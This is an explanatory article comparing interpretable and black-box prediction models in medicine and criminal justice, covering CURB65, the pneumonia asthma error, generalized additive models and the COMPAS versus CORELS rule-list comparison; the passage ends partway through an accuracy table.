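# Interpretable and Black-Box AI Models in High-Stakes Decisions

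## What interpretable and black-box models are

A predictive model takes facts about a person or a case and returns an estimate, such as the chance that a patient will die within a month or that a borrower will default. Hospitals, courts, banks and welfare offices use these estimates to decide whom to admit, release, lend to or investigate. Some models are short enough for a person to work through on paper. Others combine so many calculations that nobody can follow them, or belong to a company that keeps them secret. Researchers in machine learning, medicine and law disagree about whether models that people cannot follow should be used in serious decisions.

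### One hospital admission, decided two ways

An adult arrives at an English hospital with pneumonia, and a doctor has to decide whether to keep her in. NICE's *Quality statement 1* (2016), a standard from the body that issues guidance to the health service in England, asks the hospital to work out a score named CURB65. The patient gets one point for each of these findings:

- confusion (8 or less on a short mental test, or new disorientation)
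- blood urea nitrogen over 7 millimoles per litre
- 30 or more breaths a minute
- low blood pressure (systolic under 90, or diastolic 60 or less)
- age 65 or more

A total of 0 or 1 means a risk of death below 3 percent, a total of 2 means 3 to 15 percent, and anything higher means more than 15 percent. The doctor considers the result along with her own judgement and decides whether to send the patient home or admit them to hospital.

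Suppose the patient is 70, breathes 32 times a minute, has a urea of 6.5 and normal blood pressure, and is clear-headed. She has two points. Anyone with her chart can redo the sum and see that if the nurse miscounted and her true rate is 22 breaths, she drops to one point and into the low band. The doctor can also see that the five lines leave out the patient's oxygen level, her other illnesses and whether anyone at home can look after her, and so knows to consider those separately. It is also clear that the score changes abruptly at its cutoffs, since a patient one month short of 65 gets no point for age.

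Readers need hospital records, not just the score, to check whether it is right, including whether 7 is a sensible threshold for urea and whether patients with two points die at the stated rate.

Now suppose the hospital uses an ensemble of a thousand decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions (is the patient over 62? is her urea above 9?) that ends in a number, and the ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees. Any one small tree is about as easy to read as CURB65. The total is much harder to follow, because the patient passes through a thousand chains and her age may come up in several hundred of them, with a different threshold each time. The doctor receives a single figure of, say, 9 percent. The doctor can still check that the right age and blood results went in, or change an input and run the model again. The hospital can count how many of the patients with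 a predicted risk of 9 percent died. But nobody can tell by reading the trees whether some unusual combination of inputs, perhaps this patient's, produces an absurd answer.

The ensemble may sort patients better in return. *An Easy-to-Use Machine Learning Model to Predict the Prognosis of Patients* compared a model of this type with CURB65 in people with COVID-19. At settings where each tool flagged 89 percent of the patients who did badly, the ensemble correctly left 75 percent of the others unflagged, compared with 66 percent for CURB65. The comparison somewhat favors the ensemble because it was built for COVID-19, while CURB65 is a score for pneumonia in general.

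### The basic terms

CURB65 is an interpretable (white-box) model because a person can follow its whole path from inputs to output. No single test of interpretability works in every field. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), the best-known argument for interpretable models, describes them as models whose makers restrict their form so that they are useful to someone or respect what experts know of the subject. For tabular data, which has rows and named columns such as age, income or a blood test, makers often keep the model short because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Models for images and free text need a different restriction, since people could not make sense of a short list of pixels.

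A short model need not come from a committee of doctors. A computer can search for one by minimising a sum of two terms:

share of cases the model gets wrong + λ × number of conditions in the model

The number λ sets the penalty for each extra condition. With λ at 0.01, a condition is added to the model only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin points out that such searches are computationally hard, far harder than fitting a model without a size limit.

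A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow, because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* adds a third cause, the reader's lack of technical training. It counts large collections of decision trees as black boxes, along with deep neural networks. A neural network computes its output through many layers of weighted sums, using weights that are learned during training and can number in the billions.

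Owners of black boxes often supply a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a second method produces after training. Its fidelity is how closely it matches what the model computes. If a three-line summary of a model made of a thousand decision trees gives the same answer as the model for 90 patients in 100, it misdescribes the other 10, and a doctor who has only the summary cannot tell which 10. Even a summary that always gave the same answers as the model might give the wrong reasons. For example, a rule about walking frames might reproduce the predictions of a model that uses age and has no information about walking frames. Rudin adds that an explanation with complete fidelity would make the original model unnecessary, because people could use the explanation instead.

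Other writers use "interpretable" and "explainable" differently. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for organising explanation methods, finds three usages in the literature: some researchers say an interpretable model is explainable by default, some say the reverse, and some treat the words as synonyms. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, uses "interpretability" for how a model works internally and "explainability" for why it produced a particular decision.

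Researchers most often compare models' accuracy using the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. In a hypothetical group of five pneumonia patients, two died, with CURB65 scores of 4 and 2, and three survived, with scores of 0, 2 and 3. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the patient who died has the higher score, half if the scores tie, and 0 otherwise. The patient with 4 outranks all three survivors, which adds 3. The patient who died with a score of 2 outranks one survivor and ties with another, which adds 1.5. The AUC is 4.5 divided by 6, or 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

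Real figures for CURB65 can be close to that. *Prognostic factors in hospitalized community-acquired pneumonia* reports 0.754 for CURB65 and 0.759 for the Pneumonia Severity Index, a much longer score, in predicting deaths within 30 days. The difference was not significant. In the COVID-19 comparison, the ensemble reached 0.885 and CURB65 reached 0.843.

The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. A model that predicted double every patient's true risk would have the same AUC as one that predicted the risks correctly. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia*, a 2026 review, describes a neural network for chest X-rays that outperformed CURB65 on later patients. But in external validation, on people and places not used to build the network, its predicted risks did not match actual death rates.

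### Simplicity and disclosure

A model may be called a "black box" because it is too complex to understand or because its owner has not disclosed it, meaning that outsiders cannot see the model, its inputs or its weights. These problems need separate remedies, and a model can have either one without the other.

| | Disclosed | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple enough to follow** | CURB65 | COMPAS, probably |
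| **Too complicated to follow** | DeepSeek-R1 | Commercial language models available only through a paid interface |

COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, and the company keeps the formula secret, but Rudin infers from the documentation that people could understand it if it were published. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek published all 671 billion parameters of its language model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Anyone can download and inspect them, but doing so does not explain why the model gave a particular answer.

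A defence lawyer could check a client's score by hand if COMPAS were published. Publishing a huge neural network mainly helps people with the skill and computers to experiment on it, though they know its inputs and can test it as often as they like. Outsiders may not be able to test a secret model at all. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality estimates from a proprietary BreezoMeter model, which rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin, who recounts the episode, expects that the public will never learn what went wrong.

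Owners who keep a model secret also have a reason to make it complex. Someone free to query a hidden version of CURB65 could recover all its thresholds in an afternoon by changing one input at a time. As Rudin observes, a company that sells individual predictions therefore has an incentive to sell something harder to copy.

### Who needs to see inside

Developers need to find faults before anyone gets hurt, so they want the whole model and the data behind it. Rudin's team, for example, used records going back to the 1880s to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York. Rudin (2025) recalls in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the power company's engineers could read the team's simpler models and pointed out problems in the data.

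A doctor or loan officer who uses the output has the narrower need of knowing what the model has already taken into account, so they can add what it lacks and overrule it when it is wrong. Seeing more of the model does not reliably help them do this. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* warns that clinicians using models that highlight explainability seem less able to spot and correct major errors. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research in which experts trusted explanations that fitted their existing beliefs, whereas laypeople based their trust on how faithfully an explanation represented the model.

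A person affected by a decision wants to know which facts about her counted, whether they were correct, and what she can do about the result. She seldom wants to understand the whole model. An auditor, who examines the system without having built it, can handle a very complex model by running thousands of cases through it and comparing the results for different groups, but needs access to the model and to records of what happened afterwards. The public has an interest in more general facts, such as whether a welfare office uses a model, what the model is for, and how often it errs.

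### What makes a decision high-stakes

European data protection law offers a working definition of a high-stakes decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions that have "legal effects" on a person or "similarly" and "significantly" affect them. The article applies to decisions made by a machine alone, but the description fits any decision about someone's health, liberty, credit or income, even if a person makes it. The stakes depend on how a model's predictions are used. A hospital that uses predicted death rates to plan next month's staffing can tolerate errors that cancel out over many patients. If it uses the same predictions to decide whether to send a patient home, errors in other patients' predictions don't offset an error in that patient's.

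### The supposed price of being able to follow a model

Many developers choose black boxes for such decisions because they believe that a model people can follow must be less accurate. The classic statement of this belief is "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (Breiman, 2001), an essay by the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman. He divided statisticians into a large camp that assumes a simple equation behind the data and estimates its terms, and a small camp, including himself, that treats nature's mechanism as unknown and judges a model only by its predictions on new cases. Accuracy and simplicity, he wrote, "are in conflict". He gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave a random forest, which combines the votes of 50 or 100 varied trees, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

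Breiman supported these grades with error rates. On a set of printed letters, the forest misclassified 3.4 percent and the single tree 12.4 percent. On data from 155 hepatitis patients, the forest's error rate was 12.3 percent, against 17.4 percent for logistic regression, the weighted sum that doctors were used to reading. The gap was smaller on diabetes records, where the error rate was 24.2 percent for the forest and 25.3 percent for the tree. Breiman advised readers to aim for accuracy first and then study the accurate model to learn about the data, because "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information".

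Later versions lost much of this detail. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA illustrated a call for proposals with a smooth curve of accuracy against interpretability. Rudin notes that the curve was not based on data. Ramachandram and colleagues also chart the trade-off, but they advise regulators that accuracy and interpretability do not necessarily conflict. According to *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), the assumed trade-off still leads practitioners to prefer post-hoc explanations. Rudin replies to Breiman that his "simple" models were only straight-line equations and trees from a 1984 algorithm, and that today's better short models usually eliminate the accuracy gap on noisy tabular data.

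She argues that black boxes are rarely if ever necessary for high-stakes decisions, and says that in years of work on health, criminal justice and credit she has not found a case that required one. She has suggested a rule that would bar anyone from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

On the other side, the philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine already relies on incomplete knowledge of causes, so a model's tested reliability matters more than whether people can follow how it works. He warns that patients suffer when the demand for explanations comes before careful testing, a warning that *Putting explainable AI in context* contrasts with Rudin's view.

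The two could agree about a hospital that had a well-tested short model and an equally well-tested opaque one. They disagree when the opaque model performs better in tests, or when only the opaque model has been properly tested. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, takes a position between them. It argues that fairness rules out black boxes that decide alone, but finds the case against those that advise a clinician unconvincing. That compromise depends on the clinician noticing when the advice is wrong.

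Four questions make the dispute specific to a particular model. How accurate is the model on people whose data was not used to build it, and how accurate was the best alternative? Who was able to find its errors, and did they find them? Could the person affected learn enough to contest the decision and get it changed? What could someone who knew how the model worked exploit, either by gaming it (changing the inputs without changing what the model is meant to measure) or by attacking it outright?

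## Pneumonia risk and the asthma error

A much-cited example in favour of interpretable models concerns whether a pneumonia patient can safely go home, the same decision CURB65 is used for. In the mid-1990s a group led from the University of Pittsburgh tried to improve that decision with machine learning, partly to save money. Hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as care at home, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). The group trained a neural network that predicted deaths very well, but decided not to use it because of one line in the output of a different model.

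### The project and the rule

The group used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. About 11 percent died. Clinical experts chose 46 facts that might relate to a patient's chance of survival, from age and asthma to blood tests and X-ray findings. The group built its models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods, including logistic regression, a program that searches for if-then rules, and a neural network with about 600 weights. To imitate the doctor's decision, the researchers selected the patients with the lowest predicted risk under each model, for example the lowest 30 percent, and counted how many had died. At 30 percent, every model's error rate was under 1.5 percent.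 At settings from 10 to 60 percent, no two models' error rates differed by more than one percentage point.

Later accounts give the network a bigger lead. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression. (Rich Caruana had worked on the original project.) Those figures come from a second set of 2,287 patients and a broader outcome, which counted severe complications and some intensive care admissions along with deaths. The full results in Cooper and colleagues (2005) make the gap less impressive. Logistic regression scored 0.828 when the group built it on 1,200 patients but only 0.774 with 1,601, perhaps because of the way it selected its inputs. The rule program scored 0.851 and the network 0.863, so choosing the rules over the network would have lowered the AUC by about 0.01 on these patients,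 a difference that could be due to chance.

The rules were short statements, such as one that a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5 is at low risk (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*). The program also produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the group asked its doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them as high-risk and may send them straight to intensive care. The doctors guessed that this care worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other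 patients.

Suppose 20 in 100 asthmatics with pneumonia would die at home and 5 in 100 would die in intensive care, while 11 in 100 other pneumonia patients die on an ordinary ward. If every asthmatic in the records went to intensive care, asthmatics would have the lower recorded death rate, and any model that fits the records well would predict lower risk for them. If a hospital used that model to send asthmatics home, 20 in 100 would die. Testing on held-out patients does not expose the error, because those patients received the same care. A corrected model that predicted higher risk for asthmatics would probably get a slightly worse AUC on the same test.

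There is less evidence for the doctors' explanation than its fame suggests. Caruana and colleagues state as fact that asthmatics usually went directly to intensive care, but in his own account Caruana says only that the doctors thought this likely. Neither account gives figures. Everyone in the 14,199 records was in hospital, so admission alone cannot explain the asthmatics' lower death rate. The group's papers from 1995 and 1997 do not include the rule. The pattern itself is better supported, because Caruana's team found it again when they reanalysed the records in 2015.

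The network had been a strong candidate for a clinical trial. Nobody had seen it treat asthma as protective, but the group assumed that it did, because it had been trained on the same kind of records. They could easily have repaired that fault by retraining the network without asthmatics, removing asthma from the inputs, or relabelling the asthmatics as deaths. But they worried about faults nobody had thought of. Pregnant women, for example, might also get prompt care and so appear to be at low risk in the records. The group decided to go forward only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also given asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

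Caution may also have caused harm. In the second set of patients, doctors had sent home 18 people whom the network would have admitted, and 3 of them later had one of the bad outcomes the network was built to predict.

Hospitals did use the Pneumonia Severity Index, a points score derived from the same 14,199 patients. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) describes the score's validation on 38,039 more inpatients. The index neither adds nor subtracts points for asthma.

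### How a generalized additive model works

Two decades later, Caruana's team returned to the records with a type of model that they hoped would match the network and remain readable. A generalized additive model (GAM), which statisticians introduced in the 1980s, has a separate curve for each input and adds up their heights:

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ...

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if she survives, so its expected value, E[y], is her probability of death, p. The inputs x1, x2 and so on are her age, temperature and other facts about her. The function f1 is the curve for the first input, age. A reader finds the patient's age on the horizontal axis and reads off a number of points, positive if that age raises the risk and negative if it lowers it. The constant b is a starting score, the same for every patient.

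The function g connects points to probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome it is usually the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Log odds can take any value, so no total, however large or small, produces a probability above 1 or below 0. The formula for turning a total back into a probability is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Logistic regression is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line. A straight line cannot represent a risk that rises when body temperature is either too low or too high, so doctors on the original project had to divide such measurements into ranges by hand. A GAM with flexible curves doesn't need this step because it learns the shape of each curve from the data.

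The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used modern GAM from Microsoft, and Amsterdam's welfare office later chose one. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how it builds its curves:

1. Every curve starts flat.
2. The program takes one input, such as age, and fits a small decision tree that uses age alone to reduce the errors remaining in the predictions. It adds a fraction of that tree's output to the age curve.
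3. It does the same for the next input, and keeps going round all the inputs until the predictions stop improving.
4. It repeats the whole process on different random subsamples of the patients and averages the resulting curves.

The finished model may contain thousands of trees, like the ensemble in the hospital admission example that nobody could follow, but each tree here uses only one input. All the trees for age therefore add up to a single curve, which a person can read without examining the trees.

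The effect of one input can depend on another, which separate curves cannot capture. The program can therefore add pairwise terms, such as f12(x1, x2), after fitting the single curves. It selects pairs of inputs that explain the remaining errors and draws each pair as a coloured map, with one input on each axis. The 2015 model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs in the pneumonia data. One of them combines age with cancer. Among patients without cancer, the risk rises with age, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest adults, perhaps because their cancers began in childhood.

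A 45-year-old woman with asthma begins with the starting score of about −2.20, which corresponds to a risk of roughly 10 percent. The age curve adds about −0.27, as it does for everyone under 50. Suppose asthma adds −0.30 (an invented figure, because the paper shows this one only on a graph) and her other results cancel each other out. The first column below gives her score, and the other two show what happens if a clinician erases the asthma term or redraws it to raise the risk.

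| | As trained | Asthma erased | Asthma redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 45 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Asthma | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | −2.77 | −2.47 | −2.17 |
| **Risk of death** | 6% | 8% | 10% |

A fever above 41.5°C would add at least one point, raising her original risk from 6 percent to about 15 percent. The edits need no retraining. The program shifts each curve to average zero across the training patients, so erasing a curve does not push everyone's predictions up or down.

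Reading a curve takes some judgement. The one for age is flat up to 50, crosses zero at about 70, and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86, whereas CURB65 only adds one point at age 65. The curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86 and a dip after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement and a change in health insurance, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They attribute the dip to chance, since the data contain few people that old and the curves from different subsamples disagree there. They warn against reading any of the curves as cause and effect, because adding or removing a related input can change a curve.

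### What the 2015 model turned up

The team compared the GAM with other methods on the original split of the pneumonia patients. They also tried a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. For that they trained on 195,901 patients and tested on 100,823. The AUCs are now history, since every method in the table has newer versions:

| Model (2015) | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
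|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairwise terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The table omits the old neural network. According to the paper, its AUC on these patients was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's, which would put it level with the best GAM. The pneumonia test set contained only about 450 deaths, so chance could move any of these AUCs by about 0.01, and the ranking of the top few models is uncertain. Even so, the hospital would probably have lost little accuracy by using a model it could read.

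The asthma pattern appeared again, on its own graph, along with others that the 1990s group had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana later reported the same pattern for heart disease. He suspects that the risk looks lower in each case because these patients already see doctors, get help sooner and receive more aggressive treatment, but nobody has confirmed this.

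The heart rate curve revealed a different fault. It was high at both extremes and featureless between 40 and 120 beats a minute, where most people's heart rates fall. The team found that the data had no patients in that range. The database had stored a zero whenever a patient's heart rate was normal or nobody had measured it, so 91 percent of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0. If a hospital had connected such a model to its monitors and fed in a true rate of 80, the model would have used a part of the curve with no data behind it. Testing on the held-out patients could not have revealed this, because their records had the same coding.

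The readmission model had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, which Caruana and colleagues concede is too many for experts to examine each one carefully. They suggest sorting the terms by importance. This works well for a single patient. One patient's highest-ranked terms were 40 past hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year, so a doctor can see at once why the model predicted a 93 percent risk. But a misleading term that affects few people, as asthma might, could rank far down the list.

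### Noticing an error and knowing its cause

The history of this case supports a narrower lesson than the usual one, which is that people should be able to read medical models so that they can check them. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) states the usual lesson in general form, saying that interpretable models allow experts to verify that a model's reasoning agrees with medical knowledge.

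The group caught the asthma rule because it was plainly absurd. As Caruana says, nobody needs medical training to question it. Chest pain and heart disease escaped notice because the rule program happened not to produce rules about them. The rule sets in the 1997 study averaged 204 rules, and when rules disagreed about a patient, the program decided by a weighted vote. This made the whole set hard to follow, even though any one rule was easy to read.

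Someone who notices the rule must also judge whether it is safe for the model's intended use. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death accurately described these hospitals' patients. An insurer setting aside money for future care would want to keep it, as Caruana points out, because it makes the forecast more accurate. It becomes dangerous only when the hospital uses the forecast to decide who gets the care that lowered asthmatics' risk. The model's curves don't show this difference, so the doctors supplied it from their knowledge of what happens to an asthmatic who arrives short of breath.

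The curves also don't show how to repair the fault. The +0.30 in the worked example is a guess, and a real clinician's figure would be too, because the records contain no asthmatics treated at home. Caruana recommends keeping inputs such as asthma in the data and editing the finished model, rather than removing them before training. A likely reason is that, without the asthma input, the model would learn part of the pattern from related inputs, such as wheezing, where it would be harder to find.

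A defender of the network could add that the group never checked it for the asthma error. The group could have switched asthma from "no" to "yes" for each test patient and checked whether the predicted risk fell. Doing this for all 46 inputs would take an afternoon, and it would probably have revealed the similar problem with chest pain too. But a network can treat asthma differently for every combination of age, oxygen level and other inputs, and nobody can test them all. In a GAM without pairwise terms, the effect of asthma is one number that is the same for everyone, so reading that number is enough to find the error. The pneumonia case is good evidence that reading a model can reveal faults that accuracy figures don't show, but weaker evidence that nothing else could have revealed them.

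The researchers had identified the underlying problem without reading any model. Ambrosino and colleagues warned in 1995 that records of inpatients alone could mislead, because a patient who does well in hospital might do worse at home. Cooper and colleagues (1997) stated the assumption behind their method: anyone very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. Asthma is a counterexample. Cooper's team proposed to test the finished tool in a trial that gave only some doctors access to it. Such a trial would be required under London's argument for tested reliability, and it could catch harms that no one had predicted. But it would catch the asthma error only after some patients had been sent home, and only if it included enough asthmatics for the deaths to stand out.

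The same assumption favored the network when it was compared with doctors. Cooper and colleagues (2005) calculated that it would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients, and 5 of those 394 had a bad outcome. The doctors had sent home 280, also with 5 bad outcomes. Cooper and colleagues estimated that using the network would save about $1.5 billion a year across American emergency departments. But 132 of the network's 394 had been treated in hospital, and the researchers assumed that these patients would have done just as well at home. They stated this assumption plainly and called the analysis preliminary.

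### Catching errors one patient at a time

The developers who found the asthma rule had the whole model in front of them, doctors to consult and no patient waiting, and a single correction would have protected every later patient. A doctor on a ward would find it much harder to spot such an error because she sees one prediction at a time, and a risk of 6 percent for a 45-year-old with asthma does not look strange. The pattern is visible only across many patients or in the model itself. Several experiments have tested whether showing users more of a model helps them catch its mistakes.

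*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct test. In a series of experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model had two inputs for some participants and eight for others. Within each group, some saw the model's weights and how they added up to the price, while others saw only the price. The models gave practically the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what participants could see.

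People who saw the workings of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely. The researchers also included unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Participants who could see the model's workings were worse at correcting these large errors than those who could not. The researchers tentatively attribute this to information overload, in which people busy with the weights paid less attention to the odd apartment. The participants were laypeople with little at stake, and a doctor knows more about pneumonia than most of them knew about property. Still, this is a rare experiment that compares an interpretable model with an opaque version of the same model, and people were worse at correcting the interpretable version's large errors, the task that supporters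 of interpretable models care about most.

Most studies of clinicians have instead tested post-hoc explanations of black-box models. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians short written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they were shown came from a standard model, and others came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

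On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, but this 2.3-point difference (calculated before rounding) was not statistically significant. The age bias resembles the asthma error because both tie a wrong conclusion to one simple fact about the patient. A developer reading a GAM would have seen the bias on the age curve. The clinicians had only a handful of cases and heat maps, which showed the parts of the image the model relied on but gave little indication of why it relied on them.

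More recent work points the same way, though much of it is weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found a low risk of bias in only eight of its studies (15.7 percent). In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction and to 88.5 percent with the heat map, but the second gain was not significant. Another of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heat maps as understandable and trustworthy. These ratings can't stand in for accuracy, because a doctor who trusts a wrong prediction more is worse off.

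Some studies do report that explanations help. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is one, but it included only cases where the AI's advice was correct. In such a test, anything that makes people follow the advice will raise their accuracy, even an explanation that would make them follow bad advice just as readily.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), 19 intensive care doctors examined six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. An AI system then recommended doses, some safe and some unsafe, with explanations. The doctors looked longer at the unsafe recommendations than at the safe ones, but they did not look any longer at the explanations that came with them. The study is small, but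 it suggests that the doctors judged the doses against their own knowledge of the patient and made little use of the explanations.

An interpretable model could still help doctors at the bedside. A GAM could display "asthma: −0.30" beside the patient's score, which is far more specific than a highlighted patch on an X-ray, and these clinician studies did not test such a display. The apartment experiments are a reason to test whether it helps doctors before assuming that it does.

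A more modest approach is to tell users about a known weakness. The Pneumonia Severity Index adds only 10 points for low blood oxygen, and it recommends admission only when the total exceeds 90. A patient with low oxygen could therefore still score low enough to be sent home. MSD Manuals' *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)* notes under the table that many clinicians admit anyone with low oxygen, whatever the total.

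## The COMPAS recidivism score and a three-rule alternative

Defendants in American courts often face risk scores whose calculation neither they nor their lawyers can inspect. The best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a proprietary score that Northpointe, now called equivant, developed in 1998. On records from one Florida county, three short rules predict new offences about as well as COMPAS does.

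### What COMPAS computes

Staff fill in a questionnaire of 137 items, partly from criminal records and partly from the defendant's answers. Some items count past arrests, while others cover how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, or whether his mother was ever arrested. The software calculates a raw score for each type of risk, such as any new crime or a violent one, and converts it to a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference population. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Judges and parole boards consult the scores when they decide on bail, sentences and release. According to *Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2020), some states use other tools, with transparent arithmetic scores, for parole and probation.

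The company has published the outline of the formula. Its guide for practitioners gives the violence score as:

violence score = − w × age − w × age at first arrest + w × history of violence + w × vocational and educational problems + w × history of noncompliance

Each w is a weight, which can differ between inputs. The last three inputs are subscales that combine the answers to several questions. The company does not disclose the weights or how it combines the answers. Rudin's view that people could follow the full formula is based on this outline. A Stanford Law School factsheet (2019) on the company's pretrial scale also describes a weighted sum of risk factors. If these descriptions are right, COMPAS is a black box only because of secrecy. An equivant executive, quoted in Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion*, defends the secrecy by saying that the algorithms are a core part of the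 business.

### Three rules and a proof

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a model that anyone could read would do as well. Their program, CORELS, searched records from Broward County, Florida, and produced this list for predicting whether a defendant will face a new charge within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
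2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

A 19-year-old man with no record matches the first rule, so the prediction is yes and the remaining rules don't apply. A 40-year-old woman with three prior offences matches none of the rules, so the prediction is no. A fourth offence would change it to yes. The young man's lawyer can object at once that his clean record had no effect on the prediction, and that a woman of the same age and record would have got the opposite one. Rudin's team does not recommend using this list in court, but values it because people can see what it does and criticise it.

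CORELS minimises the share of people misclassified plus λ times the number of rules (not counting the final "otherwise"), the same kind of total as in the searches for short models described earlier. The training data covered 6,217 people, so with λ at 0.01 a rule has to correct about 62 predictions to offset its penalty. Angelino and colleagues set λ at 0.005 for the accuracy tests described below, which lowers that number to about 31.

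CORELS builds its lists from about 122 conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". Those conditions can form about 25 billion lists of five rules, too many to try one by one. CORELS avoids checking most of them by using a method called branch and bound. It works because the first rule a person matches determines their prediction, so later rules cannot correct an earlier rule's mistake.

Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33 percent of people. With λ at 0.01, its total is 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. The program now tries a different pair of opening rules, which together misclassify 35 percent of everyone in the data. Any list that opens with this pair must have a total of at least 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37, whatever rules follow, so the program can discard every such list without scoring it, including 1.7 million with five rules. It also discards any list with a rule that applies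 to too few people to offset its penalty. When several lists contain the same conditions in different orders, it continues with only the best order. Once the program has scored or discarded every possible list, the best one it has found must be the best possible. Rudin reports that this took less than a minute on the Broward data.

The proof covers only lists made from those conditions, and only their totals on the training data. Another type of model might be more accurate, and another list might do better on new defendants.

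### Accuracy in Broward County

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the Broward records for an investigation of COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues used its data on 6,907 people who received COMPAS scores in 2013 and 2014, of whom 46 percent faced a new charge within two years. In each of ten rounds, they built a rule list from nine tenths of the data and tested it on the rest. The lists had three or four rules and differed slightly in their age bands. The researchers treated a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge.

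Julia Dressel and Hany Farid ran a different comparison on the same county's data in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). Their simplest model was a weighted sum of the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. They also paid people recruited online, who needed no legal expertise, to read a short description of each defendant and guess whether that person would reoffend.

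| Share of predictions that were correct | Angelino and colleagues | Dressel and Farid |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 66.0% | 65% |
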